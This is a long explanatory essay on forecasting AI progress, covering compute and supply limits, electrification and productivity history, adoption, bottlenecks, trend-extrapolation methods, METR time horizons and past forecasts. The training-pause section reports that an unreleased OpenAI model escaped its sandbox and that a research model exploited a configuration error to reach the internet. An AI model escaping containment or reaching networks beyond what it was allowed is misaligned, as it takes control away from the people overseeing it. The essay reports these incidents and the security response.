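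Physical supply is another limit. If AI developers together double their spending on chips but factories can produce only 20 per cent more, each dollar buys 40 per cent fewer chips, and most of the extra money goes to chipmakers. Higher prices encourage chipmakers to build more factories, but factories, power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

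A shortage of computing power could hold back the research loop too, because some better algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula where capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing further without more compute. More optimistically, they suggest that researchers may have found mainly algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

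Earlier technologies also had a revenue loop. British railway companies used fares, and far larger sums from investors, to build lines that brought in more passengers. At the height of the railway mania in 1847, construction took up about 7 per cent of national income. Many investors lost heavily when traffic fell short of forecasts, though the track remained. Chipmakers have run the loop for longer, using sales of each generation of chips to pay for the next. By an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, so chipmakers needed rising sales to keep the loop going.

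### The delay in electrifying factories

Even rapidly improving AI might change the economy slowly. The standard precedent is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, yet in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

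A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned overhead shafts connected by belts to each machine. Many owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric motor, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine while the rest kept running.

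All this required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still made money. David linked the spread of electric motors to about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's power stations.

Redesigning work also helps to explain the J-curve in measured productivity, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around a new computer system. Output drops to 90, and statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity because they count the ten people's hours but not the procedures those people produced. If the firm then makes 120 units a year with the same staff, measured productivity rises by a third.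 This overstates the gain because the statisticians don't count the procedures as an input.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such hidden investment in computing would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 per cent above the official level. The theory is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak early statistics. But such statistics are also consistent with a technology that never delivers much, so they aren't evidence that a boom is coming.

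### Adoption at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that adoption moves at the pace of change in people, organisations and laws. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

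Part of their argument is that some of the knowledge an AI system needs can come only from real-world trials, whose pace its makers do not control. Self-driving cars are their leading example. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the maker of an automated car needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse. A hundred cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take 60 years to do this, and ten thousand cars about seven months. AI's ability to learn from many copies at once therefore helps greatly, but only if the public allows ten thousand unproven cars on the road. In medicine even that ability may not help, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many AI systems analyse the results.

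Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users. They cite a 2024 survey which found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The evidence since then is less favourable to them. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users four years after its release. ChatGPT reached them through existing phones and networks, whereas electricity companies had to string wires. Businesses are also using AI more intensively. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times what the same customers had spent a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. That increase is too large to come from occasional experiments by curious staff.

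Another reply is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, whereas an AI agent can document an old procedure, write the software to connect it to a new system, and draft training material for staff. This should shorten the expensive middle part of the J-curve. It helps much less with a hospital's legal liability, a union agreement or a manager who doesn't trust the results, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say these have always been the slow parts.

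The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18 to about 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, the share would reach half in a little under five years. Electric motors gained just over two points a year between 1900 and 1920. The comparison is rough, because David's figure for motors measures their share of factory power, while the Census Bureau counts a business as an AI user even if it has changed very little about how it works.

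### Weak links

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that adopting AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases could arise because coding is only part of the work. If it takes up 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, programmers can produce about 30 per cent more releases. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use.

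Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend this point to the whole economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their model, in which AI can automate tasks in producing both goods and ideas, but more of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that improve slowly, the weak links, increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.

Suppose a company needs one day to design a product and one day to get it approved. Each year, AI makes design 50 per cent more productive, while people make approval 2 per cent more productive. In the first year, the company's output grows by 21 per cent. In the eleventh, it grows by 2.7 per cent, although AI is still improving at the same rate, because design now takes up only about 2 per cent of the time.

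If AI takes over approvals as well, output could again grow by 50 per cent a year. In the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. So the disagreement is mostly about the last tasks to be automated, including whether people will choose to hand them over. Until they do, weak links also limit the revenue loop, because a customer who can't turn faster design into more finished products has little reason to keep paying more for it.

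### Pauses in training

Developers can also slow the loops deliberately. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to release.

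OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It then used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and repaired the previously unknown software faults they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports.

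A single 11-day pause takes up about 3 per cent of a year's training time. If nothing else changes, progress then continues at its old rate, 11 days behind. A delay that recurs with every model matters more, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in capability research. If one round of improvement would otherwise take 60 days, the wait extends it to 74 and slows the pace by about a fifth. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

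Short pauses seem to cost little revenue. OpenAI's sales grew by nearly 50 per cent in the quarter that contained both of its pauses, helped by price cuts and new models. In September, Dario Amodei called for a much longer slowdown across the whole industry. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A company that stopped alone for that long would probably lose customers to its rivals.

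Anthropic's finances would make a long pause harder. At the end of September it had about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion was due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In November, two months after Amodei's essay, the company said it would spend part of the money from its share sale on more computing power.

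## How to forecast a technology with feedback loops

Forecasters can extend a past trend, compare the technology with earlier ones, or model its feedback loops. All three methods are harder to use well when the rate of progress may be changing.

### Trends in time and trends in production

The general form of Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, ties the fall to cumulative production instead. The difference matters for AI because only Wright's law implies that a technology improves faster when people buy more of it.

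Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data available at a past date and comparing its predictions with what happened later. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Adding feedback loops to a forecast risks the same failure, because each extra term is another chance to fit an accident of the past.

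The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If a product's cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts its cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year. Someone who looked only at the dates would find the same 7 per cent and make the same forecast. In symbols, if cumulative production grows as e^(gt) and cost follows Wright's law with exponent w, cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with an annual rate of w × g. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case.

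Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when production growth speeds up or slows down. If cumulative production began to double every six years instead of three, Wright's law would predict a fall in cost of under 4 per cent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the more erratically production has grown, the more precisely a forecaster can estimate the effect of experience. In the paper's data on 51 products, production mostly grew too smoothly to help. Wartime factories are more informative because their output rose sharply and then collapsed.

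AI's record since 2023 has this defect in an extreme form. Use, revenue, training compute and the share of code that AI writes have all risen together, so any of them could explain a smooth capability curve. We would learn much more from a long interruption to one input while the others kept growing than from another year of joint growth. OpenAI's 11-day pause was too short to provide such a test.

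### How wrong a trend forecast should expect to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large a forecaster's errors ought to be. They treated the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

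K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks piling up. The other comes from having misjudged the trend, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation.

With yearly shocks of 10 per cent and five past changes to learn from, the typical error is about 11 per cent after one year, 32 per cent after five and 55 per cent after ten (in logarithmic terms). Thirty years of data would cut the ten-year figure to about 37 per cent. These figures assume that the forecaster already knows the size of the shocks, and estimating it from only five changes doubles the expected squared error. Farmer and Lafond checked their approach against more than 6,000 hindcasts and found that it described the real errors well, even though several of the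 technologies had clear breaks in trend.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year has yearly shocks of about 10 per cent, and one whose cost falls by 50 per cent a year has shocks of about 40 per cent. The cost of reading DNA fell fastest of all, and its shocks were almost as large as its average yearly fall. AI's algorithms improve at a comparable speed, so a forecast based on three or four years of AI data should have a very wide margin of error, allowing for slower progress as well as faster.

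### Earlier technologies as a reference class

Reference-class forecasting starts with how similar cases turned out, then adjusts for what is special about the case at hand. Nagy and colleagues apply this idea by treating every technology as a draw from one population. Pooling 62 short records gives much better evidence of how far a forecast may go wrong than any one of them does alone.

The difficulty is deciding which technologies count as similar. Nuclear power and solar panels emerged at about the same time, and both produce electricity. According to Farmer and Lafond, the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,300 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of nuclear electricity rose by a factor of two or three. A forecaster in 1960 could have included either technology in the reference class for the other.

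A forecast also depends on which technologies are chosen for comparison. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. That suited their purpose, but it means the remaining 53 show only how fast technologies improve when they do improve. Many of the 53 are also industrial chemicals, which are not general-purpose technologies. Restricting the comparison to steam, electricity and computing would leave only three cases, too few for a useful average.

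No reference class of this kind includes a technology that took over most of the research on itself, so the method is weakest where the research loop would matter most. Computing comes closest. Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that it improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. Computing is therefore a precedent for acceleration in a technology that helped to design its own successors, but the acceleration was gradual.

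### Models with explicit loops

A third approach is to specify each link in the loops, assign it a strength and run a computer simulation. Tom Davidson, who later worked on the 2026 model of linked research sectors, published a well-known example in 2023. His compute-centric model multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including research on chips and software. That research then makes effective compute rise faster.

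Two of Davidson's parameters matter most. The first is the amount of effective compute AI needs to do every cognitive task, which largely determines when it will be able to. The second is the gap between that amount and the amount needed to do 20 per cent of the tasks, which affects how long the transition takes. Davidson's central guess for the gap was a factor of about 10,000. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take four years, or two if the gap were a factor of 100. His median was about three years because AI speeds up the growth along the way.

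Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds an economic model in which investment responds to what AI is expected to earn. It also includes adjustment costs, which make each unit of capacity more expensive the faster it is built. If these costs are low, investors spend much more in advance of automation and the revenue loop runs fast, whereas high costs hold spending to the pace at which factories and power stations can be built. The date of automation in the model therefore depends on adjustment costs as well as on how much compute automation requires. Users can change such assumptions in an online version.

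*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the latest version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model used to rely on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon such a system would have. The August version can also use revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and its makers give uplift the most weight.

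Their simplified version has three parameters. Uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens when one parameter changes.

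| Assumption changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Final uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Nobody has observed the final uplift, but it matters less than the other two parameters, which are also hard to measure. In Anthropic's staff surveys, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think the pace is slower. As noted earlier, METR gives such surveys little weight.

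Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the parameters for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views when choosing parameters, although they tried not to look at the results as they chose.

The full model also lets AI speed up research after the Automated Coder arrives, and a separate parameter for how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments strongly affects the pace from then on. The August version added the time a company needs to retrain a model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Without this delay, the model had overstated the likelihood of very fast acceleration. Lifland still expects a longer timeline than the model forecasts, to allow for mistakes he has not found and for data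 shortages, since the model does not treat data separately from algorithms.

### Detecting a change in the rate

Under any method, the forecast depends on whether progress has recently sped up. The best-known evidence is METR's time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's first dataset. On the revised tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were near four months.

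These differences in doubling time can shift a forecast by years. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That would take about four years if each doubling takes seven months, a little over two years at four months, and about 20 months at 89 days.

A trend line that starts later and rises more steeply is consistent with acceleration. But it is based on fewer models, and a forecaster who picks the starting date after seeing the data can find a steep stretch in almost any noisy series. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

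*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows that the newest data points are too imprecise to settle much. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

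Extrapolating from a single strong model is even riskier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from those 12 hours, adds the jump in Anthropic's index for Claude Mythos Preview, and estimates a horizon of 87 hours. METR could later say only that the true figure was at least 16 hours. A model above the trend may mean that progress has sped up, or it may have arrived early, in which case the next model would be expected to fall closer to the old trend.

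Even a real acceleration can be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. If this training uses 1 per cent of the budget, a company can do ten times as much of it by spending only 9 per cent more overall. If it uses half, the same increase multiplies total spending by 5.5. The later doubling times of four months are slower than the earlier 89 days, which fits this argument, but some use a different success rate, so the comparison does not confirm it.

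Epoch AI used a more careful test in its April 2026 study, which found acceleration in three of four measures. For each measure, it compared eight curves, including a straight line, two separate lines, an exponential and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It also checked that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster.

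Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The data showed that progress had sped up, but not whether it would keep speeding up, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts two years later.

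A total's growth rate can also rise while the growth rates of its parts stay the same. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their joint revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

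### A steady public index and a faster internal one

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that its public capability index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The pace has held fairly steady since then. Epoch AI later gave a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 16 points a year. Yet METR found that Anthropic's internal index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Both findings can be right, for several reasons.

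The public trend follows the best model from any company. Suppose the leader scores 150 and gains 15 points a year, while a rival at 140 speeds up from 10 points a year to 19. The rival's pace has risen 1.9-fold, but the public trend will not speed up until the rival catches up two and a half years later. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was this kind of catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR found that training compute had not grown any faster, which counts against part of that explanation.

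The multiple also depends on the base period. In the example, 19 points a year is 1.9 times the rival's past rate but only 1.3 times the leader's. METR allowed for the possibility that Anthropic's early progress had been unusually slow. The public index jumped in April 2024, at the start of METR's comparison period, so METR's multiple measures a later change.

According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. The company's unreleased models rule out that reading. If a company always waited four months before release, its public curve would show the same acceleration four months late. If the wait grew from two months to six over a year, the public would see only eight months of progress in that year, so an internal gain of 30 points would appear as 20. Growing safety delays could therefore flatten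 the public index while work inside the companies continued at full speed.

Both indices also focus on tasks whose results a program can check, and AI may be improving fastest on those tasks. Epoch AI's fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little early data. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A doubling of the index may therefore overstate how much faster AI is becoming useful for research.

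### Four readings of a doubled rate

Suppose an index has historically gained 15 points a year and now appears to be gaining 30. The change may be an artefact of measurement. It may be real but last only one year, as when a company exhausts the gains from a new training method. The pace may stay at 30 points a year, or it may keep doubling every year. The table gives the total gain in each case.

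| Case | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Lasts one year | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Persists | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Keeps doubling yearly | 18 | 43 | 130 |

In the bottom row, the pace rises continuously from 30 points a year at the start to 60 after one year and 120 after two. If it rose in yearly steps instead, the two-year gain would be 90 points.

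A forecaster can give each case a probability. For example, with 20 per cent on an artefact, 30 on a one-year spurt, 40 on persistence and 10 on repeated doubling, the average two-year gain is about 57 points. METR has access to internal data, which is a reason to put less weight on an artefact. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the research loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, which is a reason to put more weight on a spurt or persistence than on repeated doubling.

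The average depends heavily on the least likely case. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from persistence to repeated doubling raises the average by 7 points. The average also doesn't show how the outcomes are distributed. On the original weights, there is a 90% chance that the gain will be 60 points or less. Someone planning for safety may care mostly about the remaining 10%, and an investor about the 90%, so both need to see the cases separately.

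Now suppose the index has gained 30 points after a year, and errors in measuring a yearly gain are typically about 8 points. This result is equally likely under a spurt and under persistence. It is about a sixth as likely if the change was an artefact and a quarter as likely if the pace is doubling. Multiplying each weight by these relative likelihoods and rescaling to 100 per cent gives 5 for an artefact, 39 for a spurt, 53 for persistence and 3 for repeated doubling. The average two-year gain has barely changed, at 55 points, but two of the four cases are now very unlikely. Only the following year's result can distinguish a spurt, after which the index would gain 15 points, from persistence, under which it would gain 30.

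Early readings are much less useful. After six months, persistence and repeated doubling differ by only 3 points, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost 7 points wide. The gap between persistence and repeated doubling takes about nine months to reach 7 points.

Evidence about causes can arrive sooner. If there is no speed-up on work that is harder to do and to check, the gains are more likely to be an artefact. If the gains follow a burst of spending on one kind of training, they are more likely to be a spurt. Forecasters should give more weight to repeated doubling only if each new model speeds up research enough to make the loop self-sustaining.

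### How earlier forecasts fared

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. It then projected when someone could afford that much computation. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Much of the error came from one parameter. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. The evidence at the time was thin, and she rounded down the rate of progress it implied. At one halving every two and a half years, algorithms become 16 times as efficient in a decade. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues give for matching GPT-2, they become about 9,500 times as efficient. An error in a parameter like this can put a forecast off by decades even if the model's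 structure is sound.

Some critics suspect that the wish for a respectable-sounding date also influenced the parameters. Cotra's 2022 revision changed several other assumptions, so the original forecast could have reached an earlier date in other ways. Nobody can test this suspicion, but it applies to any forecast with many adjustable parameters, including those that now give early dates.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, erred slightly in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. It described month by month how automated coding might lead to superhuman AI. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues judged that progress had been roughly 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The prediction that early 2026 would be about coding automation held up well, but the prediction that China would merge its AI projects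 by mid-2026 was wrong. Their largest miss was on public attention to AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen.

They were grading their own work, and part of the shortfall in uplift arose because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting level. They say that at 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the scenario gets faster as AI takes over research, so we cannot tell from a shortfall in the early, slower part how the loop will perform later. Lifland's own earlier median for a superhuman coder was 2030, compared with the model's December 2028, and in August he thought his judgement looked better than the model.

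Panels of forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on other questions) gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Models from two companies did so in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. However, people can check the answers to Olympiad problems, so this record is weaker evidence about forecasts of AI's effect on ordinary work.

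### Where forecasts stand

The table lists several forecasts from 2026. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels gave a median chance of 80 per cent that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100, and they made their forecasts in the table on the assumption that it will.

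| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Clark, May | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Institute's experts, April–May | AGI | Median 2050 |
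| Institute's superforecasters, April–May | AGI | Median 2047 |

Part of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas an Automated Coder only has to replace programmers at one company. The rest comes from disagreement about the feedback loops. Someone who expects automated coding to speed up research sharply will put the two events a few years apart, while someone who expects bottlenecks may put them decades apart.

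Halstead's figures are more cautious than the model's output, which gave 70 per cent by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. They also predate METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 24 November. Its forecasts assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows, so the pauses at OpenAI and the delays at Anthropic are not evidence against them. Anyone who wants a calendar date, however, has to add the expected length of such delays.
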